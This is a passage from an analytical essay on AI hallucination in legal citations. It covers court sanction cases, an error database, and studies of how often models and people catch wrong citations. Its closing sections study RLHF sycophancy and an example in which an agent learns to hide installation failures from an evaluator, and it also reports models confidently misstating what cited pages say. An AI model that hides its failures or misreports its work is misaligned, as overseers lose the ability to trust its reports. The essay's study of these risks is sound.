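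This is the closest the study comes to showing an increase in number, but the evidence is weak. These are two of fifteen question types, and they stand out only in hindsight. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for a false statement. Westlaw's tool appeared to rely on GPT-4, but retrieval may not explain the difference, because the tool also differed in other ways from the version the researchers tested alone.

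### Later tests

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* summarises two later studies of legal AI, but both are less useful for this question than their headline results suggest. In one, Vals AI, which evaluates AI models, tested three legal research products and ChatGPT with web search in July 2025. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT 80% and human lawyers 69%. LLRX's summary gives no separate figure for unsupported citations, and an accuracy score can miss them because a correct answer may cite a case that does not support it.

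In the other study, a randomised trial, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) had 127 law students complete legal tasks. Those who used Vincent AI, a tool with retrieval, had about the same hallucination rate as students without AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. The trial measured finished work, after any checking by the students, so what it measured is closer to what might reach a court than what Magesh and colleagues measured. But LLRX reports only one overall hallucination result, which could hide a shift from fabricated to unsupported citations.

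*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the right test because it compares the same model with and without web search, and scores separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. Its 950 opening questions cover law, medicine, research and coding, and most of the 250 legal ones come from Magesh and colleagues. Across all four fields, web search reduced the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims that failed either check from about 60% to about 30%. Many of the claims that still failed cited a suitable source for details it did not contain.

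Unsupported claims can have become more common with search only if more than half of the failures without search occurred solely because the cited source did not exist. The support scores are also less certain than the existence scores. An AI judge produced both sets of scores, and on a sample of research questions it agreed with human raters on 97.0% of existence decisions but only 87.9% of support decisions.

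*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives the clearest breakdown of citation errors. It used an AI judge to sort 5,140 citations by 15 models to statutes and other numbered legal sources. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% cited a real source that did not support the claim, and 1.6% cited a source that does not exist, which is about 28 unsupported citations for every fabricated one. Three legal reviewers checked a sample of answers and confirmed every error the AI judge had flagged. They disagreed with it on 9% of the sampled answers, where it must have missed errors, so the true number of bad citations may be higher.

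These figures show the mix of errors at one point in time, not how it came about. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, so at most 9.7% were unsupported. Nemotron 49B got only 23.1% right and invented 4.9%, which leaves 72% unsupported. GPT-5.4 therefore has few fabricated citations and few unsupported ones, whereas the best models should have many unsupported ones if models became better at avoiding fabrication by citing real but irrelevant sources. This fits the argument that the same skills prevent both errors, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what a filter would do to either.

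None of these studies shows that retrieval or filtering has increased the number of hidden errors. There is much stronger evidence that the mix of errors changes, because search brings fabricated citations close to zero in strong models while many unsupported claims remain. Whether repeated lookups replace easily detected errors with hidden ones is still largely untested. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual claims through each step a product takes. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a new benchmark for legal AI that uses tools over several steps, reports that no earlier benchmark covered such work.

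## Do court records show a move from invented cases to misdescribed real ones?

Tests of legal AI tools have not shown that hidden errors have increased, but some judges believe they are seeing more of them in briefs. In February, Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that hallucination "now often manifests as false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases", whereas fake cases are easier to recognise. Jennifer Walker Elrod is chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so other courts are likely to take her statement seriously.

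### The Fifth Circuit's evidence

The brief in *Fletcher* fits her description. A trial court had penalised a lawyer for suing without investigating his client's claims, and Heather Hersh, from the same firm, argued the appeal. The Fifth Circuit listed 21 errors in Hersh's reply brief, and none of them is an invented case. Sixteen are false quotations. Hersh attributed fifteen of these to real decisions, including four to the Supreme Court case *Fox v. Vice*, and attributed the other to the opposing side's brief.

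The other five are what Elrod calls serious misrepresentations of law or fact. Four concern court decisions. One is the claim that Lewis v. Brown & Root reversed a sanction because the record lacked evidence of vexatious intent, when the court affirmed it. The fifth misrepresentation is a false statement that the other side never served a formal motion for sanctions.

Most of these errors are not especially hard to detect. Comparing the quotations with their sources would have exposed 16 of the 21, and software can do most of that comparison. Only the four misdescribed decisions required checking whether the decision supported the claim, and for some of those a quick look was enough. For example, the brief cited Edwards v. General Motors for a point about sanctions imposed without notice or a hearing, but the decision does not mention a lack of either.

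One brief cannot establish a trend, and Elrod gives no count or source to support the word "now". In the preceding sentence, she predicts that hallucinations will become harder to guard against as models improve, and cites a 2023 law journal article by Jane Bambauer. That was the year of *Mata v. Avianca*, so the article cannot be evidence of what has happened since. Elrod lists eleven district court decisions from her circuit as examples, but does not sort them by type of error.

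She cites only one total, 239 cases of hallucination by American lawyers, from a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. That total combines every type of error, so her statement about the trend is best read as the impression of judges who read many briefs. Charlotin's database is the obvious place to test it.

### What Charlotin's database contains

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on material hallucinated by AI, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It had 1,455 entries in mid-May. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to a count of the downloaded file by the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* gives a slightly later total of 2,203, probably for the same database, and dates 1,264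 of those matters to 2026.

Vaquill AI counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Courts are reporting many more incidents, but these counts can't show whether the type of error changed, because Vaquill AI sorted the entries by party, year, tool and field of law, not by what was wrong with the citations.

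For most entries, Charlotin records the kind of error, mainly "fabricated", "false quotes" or "misrepresented", and how many items of each kind the decision mentions. A researcher could use the file to calculate each category's share in every half-year, separately for lawyers and for people representing themselves. The separation is necessary because the two groups may make different errors, so the overall mix could change if lawyers became a larger part of the database, even if neither group's errors had changed.

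The closest published result is Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which found that fabricated citations were the most frequent type among incidents from May 2023 to mid-December 2025. Misrepresented precedents, false quotations and misrepresented authorities were also common. Fabrication might not rank first if the two kinds of misrepresentation were combined, and a single ranking for the whole period cannot show whether the mix of errors changed over time.

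Charlotin's entry for *Mata*, the incident that made invented cases famous, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Misrepresentation made up 39% of these items, which is a reason to doubt that errors simply moved from fabrication to misdescription.

Twelve later entries show a similar mix. Four date from 13 November 2025, four from 16 January 2026 and four from 28 and 29 May 2026. Together they list 13 fabricated items, 12 misrepresented ones, 4 false quotations and 1 overturned case, so misrepresentation accounts for 40% of the items. The entries are not a random sample, and comparing twelve of them with one earlier case cannot rule out a trend. But they suggest that fabrication and misrepresentation have occurred together from the beginning.

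Fabricated authorities may be less common in lawyers' filings than in those of people representing themselves. All six entries for self-represented litigants include at least one fabricated authority, while three of the six entries involving lawyers include none. Two of those three list only a false quotation, and the third, Matter of Matos in New York, lists three misrepresented cases. One would expect this difference because lawyers can look up a case more easily than most self-represented litigants, but six entries per group are far too few to confirm it.

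The item counts are approximate. Castel found six nonexistent decisions in the *Mata* brief, Elrod says seven, and Charlotin's entry lists ten, perhaps because the fake opinions the lawyers later submitted cited more fake cases. Writers also cite the database's total as if every entry contained an invented case. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) says a tracker had recorded 1,345 incidents of fabricated citations as of April 2026. If the tracker is Charlotin's, as seems likely from the number, some of those entries contain only misquoted or misdescribed real cases.

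### Invented cases have not disappeared

Courts still receive invented cases, whether or not their share of errors has changed. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and found that the number was growing every year. Their collection includes Charlotin's data, so it does not independently confirm his totals.

Some lawyers and litigants continue to submit fabrications even when they know a judge is watching for them. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out* describes a New York case in which a magistrate judge noticed signs of AI drafting in August 2025, including a leftover line that referred to a "revised and more coherent version of the text". The plaintiff then filed a series of motions, nearly all of which showed signs of AI fabrication, including nonexistent cases. In April 2026, the plaintiff opposed a request for sanctions over these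 motions with a brief that again contained hallucinated citations. Judge Dale Ho granted the sanctions in June, in the same court that had decided *Mata* three years earlier.

*2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware sanctioned two lawyers in November over AI-invented authorities in a brief they had filed the year before. Such delays complicate any count by half-year, since a database arranged by decision date may reflect tools people used many months earlier.

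Appellate courts have also dealt with subtler errors this year. In D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms, the Seventh Circuit addressed a fake quotation from a real case, according to UNC Law Library. In October, according to *Commit or Abstain?*, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Invented cases and misdescribed real ones are both now easy to find, so a few examples cannot show which is growing faster.

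### Why better counting would not be enough

A full breakdown of Charlotin's file would still describe only the errors that someone noticed and a court then wrote about. Suppose that filings contain F fabricated and U unsupported citations, and that p and q are the respective shares of these that end up in a published decision. Unsupported citations then make up this share of the record:

q × U / (p × F + q × U).

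The share rises if filings contain more unsupported citations, if fabricated citations become rarer, or if judges and opponents get better at noticing unsupported ones. The hypothetical numbers below show how hard it is to tell from the record which of these has happened. They assume that 90% of fabricated citations are always recorded in a decision.

| What has changed | Fabricated citations filed | Unsupported citations filed | Share of unsupported citations noticed and reported | Citations in the record (fabricated / unsupported) | Unsupported share of the record |
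|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 10% | 90 / 10 | 10% |
| Courts read cited cases more closely | 100 | 100 | 30% | 90 / 30 | 25% |
| Each filing has twice as many unsupported citations | 100 | 200 | 10% | 90 / 20 | 18% |
| Each filing has half as many fabricated citations, and there are twice as many filings | 100 | 200 | 10% | 90 / 20 | 18% |

The record changes more when courts read more closely than when unsupported citations double. The last two rows have identical records, although AI-assisted filings have become worse in one and better in the other. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to know how many filings were prepared with AI, which nobody knows. For the same reason, the steep rise in entries does not show that the typical AI-assisted brief has become less accurate.

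Courts probably notice a much smaller share of unsupported citations than of fabricated ones. Opponents have a strong motive to report any error they find, because an exposed lawyer's credibility is "in tatters", as Charlotin told AFP in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). But an opponent needs only a failed search to show that a case was invented, while accusing a lawyer of misdescribing a real case can start an argument about how to read it.

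A decision belongs in the database only if the court also connects the error to AI. An invented case is now enough to make a court suspect AI, but a misread holding may look like ordinary bad lawyering. Liu and colleagues ran their automated checker on briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models were in use, and it found several citation errors there too. A brief whose only fault is a few misdescribed cases may therefore never lead to a decision about AI, even if AI wrote it.

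One of Charlotin's entries from January shows how the count of errors can depend on who checks the brief. In Mendez v. City of Topeka, the court did not determine whether the plaintiff's brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran his own citation checker, PelAIkan, which identified at least two, along with several misrepresentations, but the entry's tally lists one fabricated case and no misrepresentations. This is a single brief, and PelAIkan can make mistakes, but one would expect this kind of undercount if judges rarely read every cited case.

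Judges and rule-makers now seem to be paying more attention to misdescribed cases. Besides Florida's new rule, *Commit or Abstain?* lists proposals from California and Texas. The State Bar of California's proposal would make lawyers verify that authorities exist and are accurate, and the Texas proposal would have signers represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Such rules give opponents a reason to look for misdescribed cases and judges a reason to mention them. If misrepresentation makes up a larger share of Charlotin's database next year, closer attention will be one plausible explanation.

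Even the decisions that courts do publish are hard to collect completely. In early June, when Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, Lexis had put warnings about unverifiable citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. The gap was widest for state courts, with about 340 cases in Charlotin's database, 216 on Lexis and 152 on Westlaw. UNC Law Library reports that Lexis plans to label each suspected hallucination as a fictional citation, a fictional name on a real citation, a fictional quotation or a fictional holding. These labels would give researchers a second set of data by type, but it would cover much the same decisions and have much the same gaps.

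The database also provides little evidence on whether a tool's design affects the type of error. If retrieval and citation filters replace invented cases with misdescribed ones, the ratio of misdescribed to invented cases should be higher in filings prepared with legal research products than in those prepared with a general chatbot. But Vaquill AI found that 466 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". About 57 name ChatGPT or another GPT model, and some 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

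Someone could compare error types between those two small groups, although lawyers who admit which tool they used may not be typical. *Fletcher* would not help, because Hersh named six sources, including the AI products Casetext and vLex, and the court could not establish which of them, if any, had produced the false quotations.

### How a correction can hide an error

Individual cases show better than totals how one kind of error can turn into another. The clearest example is the Delaware brief in which lawyers removed the quotation marks from invented quotations. Will (2026) sets out the sequence in a 1 July order in *Leiske v. Kidd*. The plaintiffs filed the brief on 22 January, in a dispute about the advance payment of legal costs. On 27 January, the defendants pointed out its fictitious citations, false quotations and hallucinated legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed a corrected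 version the next day and blamed the errors on a paralegal's review.

The defendants replied that the new version treated the errors as typographical and still mischaracterised some of the decisions. On 29 January, the plaintiffs' lawyers complained that their opponents should have discussed the matter with them before telling the court, and insisted that the authorities were real and supported the arguments. Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer has submitted false citations. She ordered Richard Rollo, the partner who had signed the brief, to explain why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the flawed propositions, and whether he had read the decisions himself at that point.

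According to Legal 500's account of Will's opinion of 13 November, Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of an AI tool that the firm had not approved for general use. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), identifies the tool as Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search product. Rollo used it to draft and condense arguments, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities.

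The firm's policy already required an experienced lawyer to check AI output for accuracy, and Will did not punish the firm for his failure to follow it. She held that a lawyer who learns of such errors must go back to the decisions, and cannot just remove the quotation marks and "leave a fabricated legal synthesis in place".

The correction was a substitution, though made by a lawyer rather than a model. Other lawyers have made or defended similar changes. In the Oregon case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, the lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that had relied on them, which the court called a coverup, according to Vaquill AI. This left claims with no sources rather than misleading ones, as a filter that deletes only the citation would.

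In an English insolvency case, Cork v. Smith, the firm Pinsent Masons quoted a rule as giving the court a power to release liquidators from liability. Mondaq's *A Message To (Young) Lawyers* recounts that the judge looked up the rule and found no such power. The firm then conceded that a phrase the judge had identified was not in the rule, but described its wording as a "summary conclusion" drawn from several provisions. Hersh told the Fifth Circuit that she had mistaken paraphrased summaries for the words of the decisions. A lawyer who calls a false quotation a paraphrase no longer claims to give the court's or legislature's exact words, but still makes a claim about what the law is, which takes longer to check.

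The change did not deceive the defendants in *Leiske*, because the invented quotations had already made them suspicious. They reread the corrected brief closely and then found similar problems in the plaintiffs' earlier request for summary judgment. If the AI tool had produced the corrected version first, with real cases and no quotation marks, the defendants would have had much less reason to check the decisions. They might then have missed the false descriptions, in which case no count of AI errors in court would have included *Leiske*.

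## How well do people and machines catch the errors that remain?

The invented quotations in *Leiske* made the defendants wary. Without such a warning, the number of hidden errors that reach a court depends on how often the people and programs checking a brief accept a wrong citation as correct. Researchers have measured this rate in some detail for language models, but hardly at all for lawyers.

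### How often do models accept a wrong citation?

To measure how often errors are caught, a researcher needs citations they know are wrong. Apurv Verma created such citations for *Is this Citation on Point?* by altering real ones from American court opinions and legal briefs. Verma used only citations offered as direct support for a statement of law.

At the easiest level, Verma replaced the whole citation with one from an unrelated document. At the middle level, the replacement was another case cited earlier in the same opinion. At the hardest level, Verma kept the case and changed only the pinpoint page, for example from 105 to 112. The briefs came without their preceding paragraphs, so they had no middle level.

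Verma tested thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, running GPT-5.4 both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of fourteen configurations. Each model received a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited decision. If the citation pointed to a specific page, the model received only that page. It then had to say whether the citation was on point and explain why. The models did not have to search for anything, which makes their task easier than a lawyer's.

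The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations to unrelated cases and 74% to 93% of the citations to wrong cases on the same subject. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pinpoints in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. Verma's abstract describes the rate for unrelated cases as the rate for wrong cases, which leaves out wrong cases on the same subject. The 74% to 93% range is probably a better guide to how often models would catch the error when a tool replaces an invented case with a real one, because the replacement will usually be about the same subject.

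More advanced models did not reliably catch more errors. On court opinions, GPT-5 caught 55.5% of the wrong pinpoints and GPT-4.1 caught 38.4%. The newer GPT-5.4 caught 48.5% without extended reasoning and 59.8% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest, 36.5%, although it was Anthropic's most capable model in the test.

In one example that GPT-5 missed, a court had quoted a decision about Donald Trump's casino bonds for the point that "statements must be analyzed in context", which appears on page 364. Verma changed the pinpoint to page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its answer with a quotation that is not on that page. For about two-thirds of the wrong pinpoints it missed, GPT-5 wrote in its explanation that the page "expressly states" the point, or something similar. A lawyer who read only the explanation would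 have no reason to open the case.

An ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors. Most of the passages with altered pinpoints quote the cited decision word for word, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words are nowhere on the cited page. A developer should therefore run a text search first and use the model to judge what remains.

A wrong pinpoint is also a fairly mild error. The decision usually supports the statement a few pages away, so a judge who follows the citation loses time but is not misled about the law. The misreadings that worry the Ninth Circuit, such as presenting a rejected argument as the court's own view, often come with the right page number. Verma does not claim that the altered citations resemble the errors AI makes in practice. Verma first tried to have a model write subtler errors, but the model kept changing text that belonged to other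 citations.

Verma ran a small test with closer substitutes, in which the replacement was a case that the original decision had either criticised or explained did not apply. The models caught 68% to 100% of these errors, and every model did better on them than on wrong pinpoints in court opinions. These results contradict the paper's suggestion that such errors may be even harder to catch than wrong pinpoints, though the rates are rough because each set had only 33 to 37 examples.

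### What does a higher catch rate cost?

Catch rates need to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of sound citations that the checker flags, because a checker that flagged every citation would catch every error but be useless. The table gives both rates for three of Verma's models on court opinions. The last two columns show the results under Verma's stricter instructions, which told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just because the case was on topic.

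| Model | Wrong pinpoints caught | Sound citations flagged | Caught, stricter instructions | Flagged, stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |

Suppose a brief has 100 citations, 10 of them with wrong pinpoints. With the standard instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 would flag about 4 of the 10 errors and 4 correct citations. GPT-5.4 would flag about 6 errors and 12 correct citations, and GPT-4o about 6 errors and 31 correct citations. To find 6 errors, a lawyer would have to check 37 citations with GPT-4o but only 18 with GPT-5.4. With Claude Opus 4.6, the lawyer would check only 8 citations, but 6 errors would remain in the brief instead of 4.

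The stricter instructions seem to make at least some models better at telling wrong citations from sound ones. With them, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 more of every 100 wrong pinpoints and flagged only one more of every 100 sound citations. Verma concludes instead that the instructions make models more sceptical of all citations without making them more selective. That fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose catch rate rose from 59.2% to 77.9% while its false-alarm rate rose from 11.9% to 36.4%, but not those for Claude.

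### Which errors get past a checker that can search?

Verma's models received the citation to judge and its source. Liu and colleagues gave models the harder task of finding the false parts in passages from legal briefs and looking up the sources themselves.

Their test data contains 1,000 passages from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, when lawyers were unlikely to be drafting with AI. The researchers planted errors in half of these passages. They also added 300 statements about the holdings of real cases, nearly all wrong, that language models had made in an earlier study. Of the 4,499 citations in the data, 1,107 contain one of five kinds of error. The researchers used 390 of the 1,300 items for the final test.

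They ran five models as agents that decided for themselves what to look up next, for up to 30 steps per passage. The agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8 with similar tools in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. The table shows how many errors of each kind Claude Opus 4.8 and the best of the five models found.

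| Kind of error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference number belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Case does not support the statement | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong pinpoint | 52.8% | 3.6% |

Errors that a lookup exposes were caught most often, as a lawyer would expect. GPT-5's higher catch rates came with more false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted or confirmed error, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the citations in the data are false, so in a brief with fewer errors, a smaller share of the flags would be right. False alarms could not be broken down by kind of error because the models did not label what they flagged.

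The low scores for pinpoints are partly due to missing page numbers and text. Free databases often lack the page numbers of the printed reports, and a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. But the models still missed many wrong pinpoints when Verma gave them the text of the cited page.

The 83.2% catch rate for unsupported statements is more encouraging, and the test items are somewhat more realistic than Verma's. Language models wrote about 258 of the 416 such errors in the full data while trying to say what a real case had held. In the others, a model reworded a lawyer's correct statement so that it became false. For example, one reworded passage about officials who supervise parolees in Washington, D.C., named the Eighth Amendment instead of the statute that gives them their powers. Errors of this kind are easier to find than a subtle misreading,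 because the checker only has to compare the statement with the main point of the decision. Neither study gives a separate catch rate for arguments presented as holdings.

In the earlier example, lawyers who caught 30% of 40 unsupported citations missed 28. If GPT-5's catch rate held for their drafts and they read everything it flagged, they would miss about 7. This support check would prevent far more undetected errors than the filter, which prevented only 3, but it would also take much more work. GPT-5 needed an average of 15 steps for passages that typically contained two citations, and it reached its step limit on 29.5% of them. The longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000 citations.

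These catch rates also show that even with a good checker, a small amount of substitution can do harm. By the condition worked out earlier, it does harm once the share of fabricated citations replaced by unsupported ones exceeds f / u, the ratio of the missed-error rates for fabricated and unsupported citations. For Claude Opus 4.8, this limit is 6.5 / 33.6, or about 19%. For GPT-5 it is zero, because GPT-5 missed no fabricated citations. But the percentages imply that the test contained only about 31 fabricated citations, so GPT-5's true missed-error rate for them could be a few percent. At 3%, the limit would be about 18%.

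Even checking whether a cited case exists produces false alarms when the database is incomplete. The test contained 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener search did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 11%. The better agents checked other sources before deciding, such as other court documents that cite the same case.

A model that checks from memory does much worse. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* asked three models yes-or-no questions, such as whether Article 20 of the European data protection regulation covers data breach reporting. (It covers the right to take one's data elsewhere.) In 52 answers to questions with a wrong article number, the models accepted the error 19.2% of the time and rejected it 63.5% of the time. When the article number was correct, they confirmed it only 57.7% of the time. The sample is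 small because usage limits cut the whole study from 720 planned answers to 372, but models checking from memory seem unreliable both at rejecting wrong article numbers and at confirming correct ones.

The same study shows that a wrong citation can look plausible and still be easy to catch by looking it up. As the section on filters described, many of the wrong citations to the Saudi statute were off by only a few articles. The models also kept citing certain real provisions wrongly, Article 13 on 12 occasions and Article 7 on 10. When asked about rights that exist only in the European regulation, they never carried over its article numbers, which might have looked out of place. The study did not test any readers, so its claim that non-experts would find a nearby number harder to spot than a foreign one is an inference. The Saudi statute has 43 articles, so anyone who opens it at the cited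 number can find most such errors in a minute or two.

### How many errors do lawyers catch?

No one seems to have published an experiment that planted unsupported citations in a legal draft and counted how many of them lawyers or law students found. The 30% catch rate in the earlier example is therefore still a guess. Wen and colleagues measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers, but their tasks were reading comprehension and programming.

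For a human comparison, Verma's study had three legal analysts with litigation experience each judge about 23 citations from the opinions and 23 from the briefs, with the full text of the cited decision available. On average, their answers matched the expected label for 88% of the citations from opinions and 84% of those from briefs. The best analyst reached 96% on opinions, and the lowest score was 70%, on briefs.

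These figures combine sound and altered citations, and Verma collected them to test the labels rather than the analysts, so they are not catch rates. Some of the disagreements may have arisen because the altered page happened to support the statement. Still, the analysts were trained, had the source, knew they were judging support, and were given the citation to check. A lawyer reviewing a 30-page draft the night before a deadline may have the training but has none of the other advantages.

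An Australian teaching experiment comes closer to ordinary reading. Armin Alimardani, who teaches law at the University of Wollongong, trained students to verify AI output, then let them use AI for an assignment on self-driving vehicles. He describes the results in LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI*. Of the 72 students, 28 agreed to take part. They rarely cited invented sources, but more often cited real sources for claims that do not appear in them.

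Two students made errors that a reader would notice only by checking the source. One wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas, but the claim in the source applied only to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. The other correctly reported that a company's driverless trucks had moved more than five billion tons of material, but added a period, 2021–22, that does not appear in the source.

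Alimardani admits that he overlooked several such errors. He found them only when he spent several hours on each assignment for the study, comparing every claim with its source. This is one teacher's account, and it gives no count of the errors he first missed. But it shows an expert reader accepting errors on a normal reading and finding them with more time, so they were hidden errors in the sense used here. The peer-reviewed version, *Borderline disaster*, also stresses how difficult such inaccuracies are to identify.

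Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* also considered misleading summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One, who had read the cited cases, said that the AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. For instance, a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence may say that the state's courts are split and cite a case that does not show this. Interviews can reveal only the errors that lawyers noticed, so they cannot show how many went unnoticed.

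While checking GPT-5's false alarms, Liu and colleagues found 17 real errors that lawyers had left in the old appeal briefs. Most were trivial, such as a misspelt case name or volume 216 instead of 276, and a careful lookup would have exposed nearly all of them. Seventeen errors among several thousand citations is a low rate, which suggests that careful appellate lawyers leave few visible errors in their own work. However, the count includes only errors that GPT-5 flagged, and it excludes misdescribed cases because the researchers reviewed only flags for nonexistent cases, mismatched names and wrong quotations.

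Two related experiments did not measure error detection. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, did not plant a known set of errors for the students to find. *Law or Flaw* (Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek, 2026) gave criminal justice students either an excerpt from a court decision or an AI summary of it, then asked both groups the same questions. Students with the summary could not answer them correctly or fully. This is a reason not to check a brief against an AI summary of the case, which may omit the detail that the brief gets wrong.

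### Do readers relax when errors become rare?

Lawyers might catch a smaller share of unsupported citations once they stop coming across invented cases. The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Volunteers who rarely found a tool stopped searching sooner, though the tools were no harder to see.

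Some of those misses may have been hasty responses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared in a similar task when volunteers could correct their last answer. Lawyers can go back to a citation, so hasty responses should matter less for them. Deciding too early that there is nothing to find could be a bigger problem, because checking a legal source takes minutes or hours instead of seconds.

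Similar evidence comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed about 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. Both groups could see the gauges.

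A citation checker that approves most of a brief resembles that aid. If lawyers read only the citations it flags, they will miss every error it misses. In the example of 100 citations with 10 wrong pinpoints, GPT-5.4 would leave about 82 citations unflagged. A lawyer who treated those as verified would accept 4 wrong pinpoints, an error rate of about 5%, down from 10% before the check. If GPT-5.4's explanations resemble GPT-5's, some of those the lawyer reads will also confidently describe text that is not there.

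These experiments may apply only partly to reading a brief. The volunteers had no professional duty to find anything, while a lawyer who misses an error risks a fine and public embarrassment. In search experiments such as Wolfe's, the target itself became rare, but a filter that removes invented cases leaves unsupported citations as common as before. A lawyer who regularly opens the cited cases will keep finding them. Lawyers will become less careful only if they take the absence of invented cases as a sign that the other citations are sound. That is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it.

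Nobody appears to have tested whether readers relax their checking of legal text either. Alimardani suggests, as a possible explanation, that his students went through "verification drift", starting out cautious and gradually coming to trust the polished output, but he did not measure how their checking changed. If he is right, readers can come to trust a tool more just because they have seen many plausible sentences from it, even if the tool itself has not changed.

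In an experiment at Boston University, reported by Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and has trouble with complex mathematics, then gave them both kinds of task. The warning made students significantly more likely to verify the summaries but had no significant effect on whether they checked the mathematics. Some said they already trusted the chatbot's mathematical ability, and some blamed the time limit.

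The students checked where they expected errors. Lawyers have heard for three years that AI invents cases, which may have taught them to look up case names without making them more likely to read the decisions. For example, the New York lawyers in the maritime case looked up every authority but checked none of the quotations.

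## Does training on human feedback make wrong answers more convincing?

The students in Boston chose where to look for errors and could miss errors anywhere else. People who rate a language model's answers during its development make similar choices. A lawyer who does not open a cited opinion may miss an unsupported citation in one brief, but an evaluator who skips the same check may rate the answer highly, and training on human feedback then makes similar answers more likely for every user.

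Training on human feedback makes a model more likely to give answers that evaluators approve of. The model can gain approval by being right more often or, if evaluators can't tell right answers from wrong ones, by being wrong in ways they accept.

Training can make wrong answers more convincing just by changing the mix of errors the model already makes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of its unsupported citations are to cases on the wrong subject, like An's citation of Terramar, and 40% misstate the holding of a case on the right subject. Evaluators accept 20% of the wrong-subject citations and 80% of the misstated holdings, so they miss 44% of the errors. Because evaluators approve misstated holdings more often, training doubles the odds of a misstated holding relative to a wrong-subject citation. Misstated holdings then make up 57% of the unsupported citations, and evaluators miss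 54% of the errors, even though they are as careful as before and the model may make no more errors.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user already believes. To a first approximation, it does so if answers that affirm the user's belief get a higher average reward than answers that do not.

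The same algebra works for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. If a share p of the model's answers have the feature, and R₁ and R₀ are the average rewards with and without it, the direction of the initial change depends on the sign of

p × (1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀).

Training on human feedback would make unsupported citations more common if answers containing them scored higher on average than answers without them. This could happen even if no evaluator likes unsupported citations. For example, evaluators may give a higher score to a confident memo that cites five authorities and misdescribes one than to a memo stating that the model found nothing on point.

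### An evaluator who sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem formally. In its main example, an AI agent installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The agent can run the installation normally, in which case the log shows any error, or add an instruction that discards error messages. If the log is empty, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted one. An overly trusting evaluator prefers an empty log to one with an error, so training teaches the agent to hide its failures.

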